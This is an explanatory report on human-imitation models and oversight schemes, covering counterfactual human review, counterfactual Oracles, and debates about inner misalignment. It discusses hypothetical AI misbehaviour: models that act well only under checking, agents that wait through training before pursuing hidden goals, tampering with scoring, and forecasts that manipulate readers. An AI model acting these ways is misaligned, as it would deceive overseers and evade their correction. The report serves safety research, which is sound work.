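# Restricting the questions put to models that imitate humans: fixed lists, short answers, query limits and unread test episodes

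## What a human imitator is and why unusual questions make it unreliable

A human imitator is a machine-learning model trained to predict, and so reproduce, what a given person or group would say or do. Social scientists use such models to estimate how people would answer a survey. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping capable AI systems from doing harm, would like to use an imitator in place of a trusted person when an AI system needs a judgement and no person has time to give one. In both uses, the model is reliable only on questions like those in its training data, so several researchers have proposed rules for questioning it. In this report, a query is a question that users put to an imitator.

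### Why anyone would want one

The simplest reason to imitate people is that they answer slowly and their time is expensive, while machines can make many decisions quickly. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes this point in *Human in the counterfactual loop*. Predicting what a person would have said lets a machine use that person's judgement without waiting for an answer. Christiano also makes a safety argument that, if the predictor is strong, any failure is either a wrong prediction or a mistake the person would have made anyway.

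Taylor et al. (2016) reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. They think it is impossibly difficult to write down by hand a goal that captures everything people care about, and suggest as a substitute "what a trusted human would have done, given some time to think about it". A system that achieved this goal would do no worse than the trusted human would have done with the system's capabilities.

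The post *Just imitate humans*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposes putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them text, images and video, and recording what they type. The next steps are to fit a model to the record, freeze it, and run a great many copies at speeds faster than human thought. The hope was that enough copies could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI of another kind. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend the intuition behind this proposal. They argue, though it is disputed whether this settles the matter, that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a model that did so and then let everyone die would be a very poor imitation of a human.

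Even supporters of imitation concede that it limits a model's ability. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) includes the objection that there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to exceed the ability of the people it copies. Taylor suspects that, for hard tasks, copying an engineer may require a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be harder to train than a system that does engineering.

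One LessWrong user asked what people could do with imitation humans. The obvious use is to write software that asks an imitation what the right thing to do is, and then does it. A less obvious one is to put copies to work in teams, train a new imitator to copy the team, and build teams out of those imitators. The user wanted other ideas, such as using queries to imitation humans to train a quite different AI that would think about the world in ways people can follow. The user also warned that, because these are only imitations, nobody can give them problems that are too weird, or problems that someone has heavily optimised by interacting with the imitations. These are two separate conditions, and both result from how the models learn.

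### What training rewards

The developers collect pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$. Each $x$ is a context, meaning a question together with whatever the model gets to know about the person, and each $y$ is what the person actually answered. The model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives every possible answer a probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make this quantity small:

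$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

If the model gave the real answer a probability of 0.9, that example adds about 0.1 nats to the sum (a nat is the counterpart of a bit for natural logarithms). At 0.5 it adds 0.7, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6. The model therefore keeps the sum low by giving high probability to what the human really said, even if the answer was unwise. When the doctor in the data got a diagnosis wrong, the model's target is still that wrong diagnosis.

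Specialists call this behaviour cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes it as turning imitation into ordinary supervised prediction. A current example is Chiron, which Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) present in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*. They start from a general language model, hide some of one person's questionnaire answers, and train the model to predict them from the rest. For example, the model might be given a respondent's attitudes to family and work and have to predict which option that respondent picked when asked how justifiable it is to cheat on taxes. To imitate groups, they train the model on many different answers to the same prompt, so that its probabilities come to match the spread of opinion. They had to construct the individual respondents for that part, because published experiments mostly report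 only averages and spreads.

### Where the promise stops

The questions in the training data cover a certain range and come up with certain frequencies. That range, with its frequencies, is the training distribution; call it $D$. With plenty of examples, the training loss approaches

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, H\big(p_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

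The first term, the entropy, measures the human's own unpredictability, which no training can remove. The second, the KL divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the human's, and is zero only when they are equal.

A good training score shows only that the second term is small, and that term is an average over $D$. Suppose the average is a very good 0.01 nats, and that some kind of question makes up one in 100,000 of the training examples. The divergence on those questions could then be as large as 1,000 nats without lifting the average above 0.01. If the human always gives the same answer to a question, a divergence of just 10 nats means that the model gives that answer a probability of about one in 22,000. On a kind of question that never occurs in $D$, the score puts no limit on the error. Such a question is off-distribution, meaning unlike those in training, so good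 training results give little assurance about the model's answer to it.

In the extreme case, the imitator is just a lookup table. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) explains that behaviour cloning then copies the human's observed proportions in every situation in the data, and picks uniformly at random in every other. If a doctor said "rest" to seven out of ten patients with a certain complaint, the table gives "rest" 70% of the time. For a complaint that isn't in the data, with five treatments on offer, it gives each one 20% of the time. A neural network does much better because it applies patterns from similar questions, but neither the training score nor a test on new questions from the same distribution measures how far those patterns carry over.

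*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that even an ideal reasoner would face this difficulty. A Bayesian imitator keeps many hypotheses about the human and weighs them by the evidence. In a novel setting, it has to give meaningful probability to actions the human would never take, because it doesn't know enough to rule them out.

In a conversation, the context for each new answer includes the imitator's own earlier answers. One slightly inhuman reply creates a context that no human conversation contained, which makes the next reply less reliable, and the errors can compound. In the standard analysis, the total error can grow with the square of the number of steps. Foster and colleagues prove that for models trained on the logarithmic loss above, the total error grows at most in proportion to the number of steps if the expert is deterministic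 and the model uses the same parameters at every step. Long conversations may still lead the model into unfamiliar contexts, but with less harm than people had assumed.

### Strange questions and searched-for questions

A question can fall outside the training distribution simply because its subject is unusual. Suppose developers train an imitator on a hospital doctor's answers to patients, and someone then asks it to govern a country, which includes deciding whether the central bank should raise interest rates this month. The model will answer, as it always does, and may sound just like the doctor. But nothing in the data shows what this doctor would say about interest rates, let alone after a year in office.

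Taylor retells an old parable about a subtler gap. The US army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it performs suspiciously well. But the photos showed all the Soviet tanks in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network was sorting them by brightness. An American tank on a sunny day is unusual relative to the training data, but it looks ordinary to people, who may not know their data well enough to notice.

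The other way a question can be unusual is that a search selected it. Suppose a model imitating a doctor is excellent on questions about medicines and gives a dangerous answer to only one ordinary phrasing in 10,000. A patient who asks once runs a 0.01% risk. If a program writes 100,000 ordinary phrasings, puts them all to the model, and keeps the one that makes it most willing to approve a double dose, about ten of them will produce an error, and the chance that none does is roughly one in 22,000. The phrasing it keeps may look routine, and any of the 100,000 could have come from a patient, but the program chose it by searching for the model's errors, and patients don't choose their questions that way.

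People and programs can search for a model's errors without intending to. A planning program does this when it drafts thousands of plans and keeps the one the imitated human rates highest, because a plan can earn a high rating either by being good or by triggering an error in the model. A user who rewords a question until the reply is agreeable does the same. Optimisation pressure is how hard a person or program has searched for a question or answer that scores well by some measure. The more of it there is, the more likely it is that the top score comes from an error. In an experiment with a predictive language model, Cohen and colleagues found that the model did not readily rule out simple behaviours and that an optimiser exploited this.

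*Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021) makes much the same distinction for machine learning in general, between extreme hazards and adversarial threats. The remedies differ too. Developers can deal with strange questions by gathering more data, or by having someone screen the queries and reject the odd ones. Screening does little against a question found by searching for errors, because it looks normal. More data helps by making errors rarer, but whoever is searching can search for longer. In Taylor's version, the Soviets learn about the tank detector and disguise their tanks to fool it, as spammers do with spam filters. Statistical guarantees that assume the test questions resemble the training questions then no longer hold.

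### The limits of the human being copied

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes often on AI safety, doubts that the human is always a good standard for the right answer, as this section has assumed so far. In the discussion under *Just imitate humans*, a commenter called shminux objected that people are reasonably benign while they have little power over others, but that this changes in unusual cases. Dai agreed and extended the worry to extreme or unusual circumstances in general.

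Dai argues that human values came out of a narrow range of experience, much as a model's behaviour comes out of its training data. He imagines someone playing a game on a very powerful computer who discovers that it has evolved creatures that seem sentient. The player has to decide whether it is acceptable to switch the game off, and whether it matters if the state is saved first or if identical creatures are living in another copy elsewhere. People have no experience of such cases to guide their intuitions, and leaving the game running is not a safe default, since it might waste resources that could do more good. Dai came to think that people judge sensibly only within a small, hard-to-define range of situations, and often judge badly outside it. He also thinks that a search could find inputs that mislead people, as it can for models, because an AI looking for arguments that move us could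 find some that are wrong and extremely persuasive.

Other researchers thought the analogy was weaker, because people can reason explicitly and notice when they are confused, and explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike the ones humans evolved in. Dai partly agreed, but doubted that this safeguard would survive heavy optimisation. Even a mild version of his point matters for imitators, because a copy is safe to rely on only where it is accurate and the original is sound. More training data can make the copy accurate in more situations, but it can't improve the original's judgement. If the doctor would be a bad choice to run the country, a perfect copy of the doctor would be too.

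### Four ways to restrict the asking

Another failure can occur even on ordinary questions. A prediction is self-confirming if it comes true because people act on it, as when a forecast of a bank run sends customers to the bank. If training rewards a model for accuracy measured after people have read its answers, the model may become more likely to give self-confirming predictions.

The proposals draw on four restrictions, singly or in combination:

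- With a fixed question list, the designers settle the questions before anyone uses the model and don't change them in the light of its answers, so nobody can steer towards its errors.
- With low-bandwidth answers, the model can only pick from a short list set in advance (eight options carry three bits), which leaves little room for a harmful or manipulative message.
- With a cap on queries, users get a limited number of questions or turns, which limits both the optimisation pressure and the distance a conversation can drift.
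- With counterfactual evaluation, a machine scores the model's answers only in unread episodes, which are randomly chosen rounds of question, answer and scoring in which no human sees the answer, so the model has nothing to gain in score from influencing its readers.

Each of these restrictions limits what users can ask or learn. A doctor who may answer only yes or no cannot mention a drug interaction that nobody asked about, and a questionnaire fixed in January has no item on an epidemic that starts in March. For any such scheme, we therefore need to know both which failure it prevents and which questions and information it excludes.

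## Consulting a real human at random: Christiano's human in the counterfactual loop

An imitator trained on a doctor's old answers is unreliable about interest rates because nobody asked the doctor about them. One remedy is to draw the training questions from situations the system encounters in use, so that the examples change as its work changes. Christiano proposes this in *Human in the counterfactual loop*, a post on Arbital, for machines that make many decisions quickly.

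One of his examples is a system that buys and sells assets. A simple rule, such as buying anything likely to cost more tomorrow than today, will sometimes lead to a bad purchase. The authorities might freeze the asset, or the purchase might be illegal or unethical. Nobody can list every exception in advance, but a person looking at a particular purchase would often spot one.

### The protocol

Each time the system needs a judgement, it goes through three steps:

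1. The system flips a biased coin. Christiano's example is a 0.001% chance of heads, or one in 100,000.
2. On heads, the system sends the case to a human, with the relevant background. The human can answer long afterwards, and the answer becomes a training example.
3. On heads and tails alike, the system predicts what the human would say if consulted, and acts on that prediction.

The human therefore never decides a case directly. Even when the coin lands heads, the system may have bought the asset before the human objects, so consulting the human can improve later predictions without preventing the mistake it uncovers.

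The word "counterfactual" refers to the other 99,999 cases in 100,000, where the system predicts the outcome of a consultation that never takes place. This need not be harder than ordinary prediction. If the predictor has no information about the coin, it only has to estimate

$$P(\text{human's answer} \mid \text{case},\ \text{heads})$$

and every consultation supplies an example of exactly this.

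Because the system doesn't wait for the human, the human can be slow. A person who would have had seconds to approve a purchase can spend a day on it, and the predictor learns to give the considered answer. Christiano suggests that a group or even a whole democracy could fill the role, though he notes "a few practical issues". He also proposes a test in which people record the circumstances of some decisions, others think each one through at length, and the experimenters check whether the machine or a human better predicts the conclusions of that deliberation. If the machine does, he thinks the case against letting it decide becomes much weaker. He would apply this even to the common human rights objections to autonomous weapons, though he worries more that such weapons make killing cheap.

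Christiano gives two reasons for not lowering the chance of heads to zero. First, an overseer whom the machine consults once a century may forget what the job is. This is easy to avoid, since one person who reviews a few decisions a day can cover a warehouse with thousands of machines. Second, the predictor needs data, though a better predictor needs less. Someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can predict an objection to dropping them without having seen a box dropped. A weak predictor may need frequent consultations, although many similar machines can share the answers.

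### What random selection guarantees

In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano compares the scheme with ordinary machine learning. Developers usually collect and label examples, train a model on them, and then put it to use. This can fail because the examples go out of date as the world changes, or because they contain an accidental pattern, like the weather in the tank photographs. Both problems would shrink if the training examples were a random sample of the cases the model handles in use, and if training never stopped.

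He adds a condition about timing. The model gives its answer first, and only then does a random draw determine whether the case becomes a training example. (In the protocol above the coin comes first, which makes no difference as long as the predictor cannot tell how it landed.) Let $\ell_t$ be the model's error on case $t$, measured against what the human would say, and let $C_t = 1$ if the draw picks that case. If the draw is independent of the case and of everything the model had to go on, then

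$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_t \mid C_t = 1] = \mathbb{E}[\ell_t \mid C_t = 0]$$

The expected error is the same on reviewed and unreviewed cases, so the average error on the reviewed cases is a fair estimate of the average over all cases. Suppose the army had used its tank detector in the field and sent a random 1% of the pictures to an expert. American tanks would have appeared in sunshine about as often in the expert's sample as in the field, and the detector's reliance on brightness would have shown in its score.

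The same reasoning applies to a model that would behave well only when someone is checking. Nobody decides whether a case will count until the model has answered, so the model cannot tell checked cases from unchecked ones. The guarantee fails if the model can predict the draw, but Christiano would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random number generator to pick their training cases. He considers the whole scheme overkill for most purposes. It interests him because the existence of a fairly cheap and almost perfectly robust solution suggests that accidental patterns and the cost of labels will not rule out supervised learning as a way to control very powerful systems.

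### Ten consultations in a million decisions

The equation concerns expected error, which can be low even if the predictor occasionally makes disastrous mistakes. Suppose the trading system makes a million decisions and people review 0.001% of them, or about 10. Suppose also that once in 10,000 decisions the predictor approves a purchase that the human would have forbidden, which adds up to about 100 failures. The expected number of these failures among the reviewed decisions is 100 × 0.00001, or 0.001, so in about 999 out of 1,000 such runs the reviewers see none.

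Ten clean reviews are weak evidence, because a predictor that got a quarter of all decisions wrong would still pass ten random reviews about 6% of the time.

Reviewing more decisions catches failures sooner but takes more human work. Each failure has the same chance $p$ of being reviewed, so on average $1/p$ failures occur up to and including the first one a human sees, no matter how rare failures are. Rarer failures take longer to accumulate. The table assumes, as above, about 100 failures in a million decisions.

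| Chance of consultation | Reviews per million decisions | Failures among the reviews | Average failures up to the first one reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | 0.001 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 | 100 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 10 | 10 |

If each review takes an hour, the 1% row already costs about five years of one person's working time.

Whether this is acceptable depends on how much damage a failure does. A firm can tolerate a hundred failures that lose $50 each, and over a long enough period random reviews will show roughly what they cost. But if a single failure can bankrupt the firm, even one is unacceptable, and almost certainly nobody will review it. The logarithmic training loss ignores this difference, because a confident error about a $50 purchase adds as much to it as an equally confident error about a ruinous one. Designers could ask for more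 reviews where the stakes look high, or let the imitator choose when to consult, but both approaches require recognising the dangerous cases beforehand.

For rare cases, as in the example of the boxes, Christiano relies on the predictor's ability to model people. A good predictor may well anticipate an objection that no human raised in its training data. But this would depend on the predictor's ability, and random selection does not guarantee success.

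### Dai's restatement

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Dai (2019) argues that Christiano's scheme is the same, in machine-learning terms, as a proposal by Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, for a question-answering AI that gets a score only when nobody reads its answer. Dai says Christiano applies the idea to imitating humans. Dai's description has four parts.

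The training is supervised, which means that a program measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one. In reinforcement learning, the model gets a reward for results, and it may learn to get the reward without doing the task.

The correct answers have to be independent of the model. People may look at the question when they produce the correct answer, but the model's answer must stay hidden until the scoring. Christiano's loop needs care because the system acts at once and the human may answer a week later. If the purchase has raised the price by then, and the reviewer knows it, the prediction has influenced the answer used to score it. The reviewer should see only a record made before the purchase. Even this doesn't help when other people run similar models, as a commenter under Dai's post pointed out. Each developer can hide one model's forecast during a training episode, but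 the others' forecasts still move the market, and the models might learn manipulative predictions from one another unless the developers coordinate their random draws.

The third part is online learning. The model never stops training, so it can eventually adjust when the world changes. Dai warns that until it does, a model built with current techniques "might perform very badly, possibly in a malign way", and this period can be long if humans are rarely consulted. Suppose a new law forbids 1% of the purchases that the trading system considers. If a human reviews 0.001% of decisions, the system will make about 10 million decisions on average, including 100,000 about forbidden purchases, before a forbidden purchase is reviewed. A predictor that learns only from its reviews could not adjust before then, but one that reads the news could adjust much sooner, and Christiano does have in mind algorithms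 that notice trends and anticipate changes.

The fourth part is the random selection of training episodes, for which Dai quotes Christiano's guarantee.

### Learning while in use

More recent work gives reasons both for and against a model that keeps learning. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) that a model with frozen parameters cannot copy the way people learn over weeks and months. He imagines developers giving several linear algebra textbooks to a language model whose training data contain none of the subject. He predicts that the model could not build on them, because it produces each new word from the same fixed parameters in a limited number of processing steps, too few to get from matrices to eigenvectors. A human student could make that progress because her brain changes as she reads.

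Others replied that a model can write notes to itself, and that training could teach it to write notes it can use. Byrnes answered that such notes are like more pages of a textbook the model can't understand. Nobody has tested this, but if he is right, Christiano's slow and careful overseer is harder to imitate than a hurried one, because a person who thinks about a case for a month may learn something new.

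But continued training can also do damage. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge as they learn, and that whatever makes a model refuse harmful requests sits in the same parameters as everything else. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) adds that a model is likely to drift towards whatever its training during use rewards, much as people paid by the hour can become less honest about their hours. Drift is less of a worry in Christiano's loop, where the training rewards agreement with a human who had time to think. The worry about overwriting applies in full, because ten reviews of ordinary purchases could spoil the model's predictions about cases unlike any of the ten.

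### Dai's unsolved problems

Besides the risk during adjustment, Dai lists four problems that random selection leaves open. All of them affect predictors in general.

He calls one of them safe approximation. If a model cannot predict a person exactly, its best approximation might be something that reasons like a human but has values no human has. In the second, which he calls reward takeover, the model predicts that a hostile government or another AI will one day control its training data, and starts giving answers that suit the future controller. In the third, benign induction, the model might infer that it is inside a simulation whose operators will change the training signal at a particular moment, and might then give the answers that they would reward.

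The last is inner misalignment, where the trained model scores well in training but pursues something other than the objective it was trained on. Dai first wrote that a simple, secure scoring program makes cheating on the score impossible. In the comments, Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected that the scoring program runs on a physical machine, which a capable model might tamper with. Christiano replied that the training procedure doesn't push a model towards tampering, so the danger comes from what kind of model training happens to produce.

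Dai then explained the difficulty by comparing two models. One tries to make its answer match the correct answer. The other tries to minimize the recorded error, and would alter the record if it could. As long as neither has a chance to tamper, they give the same answers and get the same scores, so training cannot distinguish them. Dai soon noticed that even the first model might cause trouble, because it could also get a match by changing the correct answer, for example by influencing the human. The designers want a model that tries to match the human while ignoring any influence it has over what the human says, which he called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

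Another disagreement was about whether a model might give a worse answer now to score better later. Dai thought ordinary training would remove such a tendency, since each adjustment reduces the error on the current case alone. Evan Hubinger, who also works on alignment, was less sure. He thought a model that also optimises for later episodes might be simpler than one whose objective stops at an artificial boundary, and that training might produce it for that reason. Christiano said that most algorithms in use are known to optimise, at least roughly, for one episode at a time. Hubinger's worry, though, was about the model that training produces, not the training procedure Christiano was describing.

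### Krueger's argument and the reply

The discussion so far applies to any predictor, but David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, thinks that imitating people is especially likely to go wrong in this way. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), he argues that because human decisions come from planning, a flexible model that imitates them well and favours simple explanations should end up containing something like the planning process. The model's version probably won't be exactly right, so training might produce a planner whose goals differ from the human's and which, like many planners, has reasons to gather resources and power. In Krueger's example, the person plans over a limited period and the model learns to plan without the limit.

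Cohen and Hutter, whose general case for the safety of imitation came up in the previous section, answer Krueger's argument and five others. Their case covers only pure imitators, so it excludes the leading language models, which, as Cohen and colleagues point out, developers train further by reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter read Krueger as claiming that "achieve this goal optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve this goal as a human would", so a learner will learn the first. They reply that a learner has to explain all its data, and a model that acts like a person in most situations and like an optimal planner in a few is more complicated than one that acts like a person throughout. An optimal planner could not explain the rest of the data either, if "optimal" means seizing control of the world first to make sure of success. No human has ever worked like that, and even someone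 who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to tell from a machine that does.

A small calculation shows how strong this reply is. Suppose the unlimited planner takes 100 fewer bits to describe than the human one, so that a learner which weighs explanations by simplicity starts out favouring it by a factor of $2^{100}$. Suppose also that, on a training example where the two would behave differently, the human planner gives the person's actual choice a probability of 50% and the unlimited planner gives it 1%. That example shifts the odds towards the human planner by a factor of 50, or about 5.6 bits. Eighteen such examples outweigh the 100-bit advantage, and a large data set would contain far more.

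The calculation depends on how often the two explanations disagree. A planner bent on seizing the world would disagree with the human on almost every decision. Krueger's own example is harder to dismiss. Suppose a model copies the trader's habits, fatigue and typing errors, but plans fifty years ahead where the trader plans five. Both make the same routine purchases. They differ only when something offers a large payoff decades away, such as a chance to gain lasting control over a supplier. If this happens once in a million decisions, and people review one decision in 100,000, the system makes 100 billion decisions for each informative example and 1.8 trillion for eighteen. Cohen and Hutter also argue that an advanced algorithm will find any small change to the model that would explain the data better, but here almost none of the data would favor such a change.

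So the reply works against the ruthless optimiser but not against the nearly human planner. Their observation that no human has ever gained total control over humanity has a similar weakness, because it also means that no training example shows what a human would do with such control. It is much less clear that the remaining error is dangerous. A trader who thinks fifty years ahead may be as decent as one who thinks five years ahead, and Krueger himself accepts that mistakes in imitation may be fairly harmless. He also suggests that designers could choose a type of model that cannot easily represent planning, and says he is quite uncertain how much the issue matters.

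### Christiano's argument from simulated universes

Cohen and Hutter also answer an argument from Christiano that resembles Dai's worry about simulations. It concerns an idealised predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced its data and gives shorter programs more weight. Some short programs describe entire universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in a few of those. Suppose these beings work out that someone is using such a predictor for important decisions. They could make their universe output exactly the data the predictor has seen so far, followed at a critical moment by a false continuation that serves their own ends. Their program has predicted perfectly up to that moment, so the predictor gives it substantial weight and repeats the falsehood. Cohen and Hutter note that Christiano thinks this only possibly applies to the advanced systems people will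 actually build.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings are unnecessary. To match our data, the beings would have to pick our world at random from all the worlds that are important and exploitable. A program that picks from the same worlds with no beings in it explains the data equally well and is shorter.

Cohen and Christiano had already argued about this in 2021, without settling it, under Cohen's post *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*. Christiano held that the attempt would be only a small handicap, because beings who decide to try it with a probability of only 1% make their program about 7 bits less likely to match. Cohen answered that the beings cannot know which events in their universe count as the program's output. His illustration has 80 output instructions with three possible settings each, which makes $3^{80}$ combinations, so a single guess would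 carry a penalty of about 127 bits. Christiano replied that the beings could ignore every setting that nobody can control and aim at many of the others at once. He added that a program which reads its output from one ordinary camera on Earth needs an unlikely setting too.

Cole Wyeth, who had earlier rejected Christiano's argument, partly accepted it in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). The idealised predictor ignores the fact that it must run on a machine inside the world, and he now thinks this mistake might let the beings manipulate its predictions. But he lists many conditions their universe would have to meet, including that it is simple, that it evolves intelligent life fairly early, and that its inhabitants have enormous computing power and care a great deal about other universes. He guesses that the predictor is probably not malign in practice. *Am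 I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a more basic doubt. No computer can carry out the idealised calculation, so it is unclear what it would mean for the beings to search for someone who uses it.

The discussion under Wyeth's post matters more for real systems. One commenter pointed out that a version of the predictor that a computer could run has a limit on its total error. Over its whole lifetime, it loses at most a fixed number of bits compared with any good program of limited size. Another replied that a predictor with goals of its own could wait any length of time and then make its errors where they best served those goals. If the limit is 1,000 bits and a disastrous answer uses up 20, the theorem allows 50 disasters and doesn't restrict when they happen.

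### A model that waits

Hubinger and four co-authors described the most direct version of this worry in 2019. Training might produce a model containing an agent with its own goals. The agent would behave well during training so that training doesn't change it, then pursue its goals once training is over.

Cohen and Hutter give two replies. The first is that during training such an agent only has to approve the output of whatever part of the network is really imitating the human. "A rock could do that", they write, and training should gradually replace the agent with something as simple as a rock. They admit that this argument depends on how developers build the network and is not conclusive. The second is that the agent would have no reason to believe its choices affect the outside world, since it has never observed them doing so.

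This second reply suits the case they consider, a model that learns from a fixed record of human behaviour, but it fits Christiano's loop badly. The trading system acts on every prediction. If it buys heavily on Monday and the price rises, the higher price appears in Tuesday's cases, some of which become training examples. Those examples contain evidence that the model's answers change the world.

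In another respect, the loop makes things harder for an agent that waits to misbehave. Training never ends and any answer may become a training example, so a model that misbehaves often will eventually be corrected. But an agent that needs only one bad answer can choose when to give it. At Christiano's rate, there is a one in 100,000 chance that a human reviews that answer, and the system will have acted on it either way.

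## Scoring only the answers nobody reads: Armstrong and O'Rorke's counterfactual Oracle

In AI safety research, an Oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. It has few direct means of doing harm, but it can still change the world through people who act on its answers, just as a forecaster can move prices if enough people listen. In 2017, Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed the counterfactual Oracle, which is scored only on answers that nobody reads. If the question is what a certain person would write, the Oracle is a human imitator.

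### How an answer makes itself true

*Predicting perverse donors* describes a manager who receives a forecast of ten million dollars in profit. The manager puts all the money into the only project that could earn that much and cancels the rest, and the extra financing makes the project succeed. In another example, the AI predicts a profit of £192,116,518,914.20. The digits spell SUPERINT when split into 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20 and turned into letters. This is a hint to build a superintelligence, which would then earn exactly that profit. The AI only has to work out that the number would come true to give this answer, and need not be malicious.

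Often, more than one answer would come true if the Oracle gave it. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, imagine a highly trusted Oracle that people consult about the stock market. A forecast of a rise would lead people to buy and push prices up, while a forecast of a fall would lead them to sell and push prices down. Either forecast would be right, so something other than the facts must determine which one the Oracle gives.

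Training on accuracy can decide it badly. Suppose that when people read the answer $o$, the outcome has mean $\mu(o)$ and variance $\sigma^2(o)$. The expected squared error is then

$$\sigma^2(o) + \big(\mu(o) - o\big)^2$$

Both terms depend on the answer, so a model can lower its error by moving the outcome towards its forecast or by making the outcome less variable. Rubi and Johannes worry about what a very capable model might do to lower its error, since life is chaotic and the most predictable worlds may be ones in which people are dead or under a hostile system's control.

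### The reward

In Armstrong and O'Rorke's design, a random draw makes a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes unread. Armstrong calls this event an erasure. The machine keeps the answer sealed until it has recorded the true value, and then it computes the score. In all other episodes people read the answer and the Oracle scores nothing. Write $F$ for the quantity in question, $o$ for the Oracle's answer, and $I_E$ for a number that is 1 in an unread episode and 0 otherwise. The reward is

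$$R = I_E \times S(F, o)$$

where $S$ is a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting what it believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. For a forecast that consists of a single number, the squared error with a minus sign, $S = -(F-o)^2$, rewards reporting the expected value. To see why, write $m = E(F \mid E)$ for the expected value of $F$ given that nobody reads the answer. Then

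$$E\big[(F-o)^2 \mid E\big] = \mathrm{Var}(F \mid E) + (m - o)^2$$

The variance no longer depends on $o$, because an unread answer doesn't affect $F$. The other term is zero when $o = m$ and positive otherwise. For instance, if $F$ is equally likely to be 4 or 8, the expected squared error is 4 for an answer of 6, 5 for an answer of 7, and 8 for an answer of 8.

Over all episodes, the expected reward is $\varepsilon \times E[S(F,o) \mid E]$. The factor $\varepsilon$ makes rewards rarer without changing which answer is best, so the best answer is always $E(F \mid E)$. This holds only if the Oracle cannot influence the draw. Under squared error the score is never above zero, so an Oracle with some control over the draw would do best by making sure people always read its answers.

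*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) traces the possible paths from the answer to the reward. When people read the answer, the Oracle can influence the world but its reward is fixed at zero. It can earn a reward only when nobody reads the answer, so it never has both the ability and the incentive to influence the world in the same episode. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the same design with a second copy of the world where nobody reads the answer. The reward depends only on that copy, so the diagram shows no incentive to change the actual world.

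Christiano asked whether the design needs a reward at all. It doesn't, according to Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*. A model that predicts the next item in a series can receive a special message, $e$, whenever an erasure happens. For a history $h$ and any two predictions $p$ and $p'$, a well-sealed setup guarantees that the next observation $x$ satisfies

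$$P(x \mid h, e, p) = P(x \mid h, e, p')$$

The users then always ask for the best prediction given $e$, even when they are about to read the answer. They should take it to mean "had we not seen this, here is what would have happened". They can also ask for the prediction without $e$ and compare the two. A large gap is a sign that the forecast would influence what it predicts.

### Predicting what a person would write

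Now let $F$ be the advice that a hospital doctor would write about a case. In an unread episode, the doctor writes the advice without seeing the model's version, and a machine compares the two. In the other episodes, the doctor does nothing and the model's prediction goes into the patient's file. Because the unread episodes are chosen at random, this imitator has the sampling guarantee that Christiano described for his scheme.

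Squared error is a poor rule for this purpose. If the doctor prescribes 10 mg half the time and 20 mg the other half, the best answer under squared error is 15 mg, which the doctor never prescribes. A better score is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the doctor's actual words. This score is strictly proper, because its expected value falls below the best possible by exactly the KL divergence between the doctor's probabilities and the model's. Its negative is the ordinary training loss for imitators.

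As in Christiano's loop, the human's answer has to be independent of the model's. If a doctor tends to agree with whatever suggestion is on the screen, a wrong suggestion would get a perfect score. Even with independent answers, the predicted text could do harm if the person who would have written it was hostile.

### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rorke illustrated the design with a neural network that forecasts the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody reads the forecast, company number $i$ earns $26 - i$. If investors do read it, the profit becomes

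$$0.7 \times \text{unread profit} + 0.6 \times \text{prediction}$$

so that a rosy forecast brings in money and raises the profit. Take the company with an unread profit of 6. The counterfactual answer is 6. Once investors have read it, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

A network that trained on read episodes would see the 7.8 and raise its forecast. The next profit would be 8.88, then about 9.53, and each round would close 40% of the remaining distance to 10.5. There the movement stops, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The other companies follow the same pattern:

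| Unread profit, and so the counterfactual answer | Profit once investors read that answer | Forecast that makes itself true |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 13 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 26 | 35 |

The counterfactual answers are too low by the same proportion for every company, so an investor who only wants to know which company will earn the most still gets the right ranking. That depends on readers reacting to every forecast in the same way. If they rushed to invest in famous companies and ignored obscure ones, the ranking could change.

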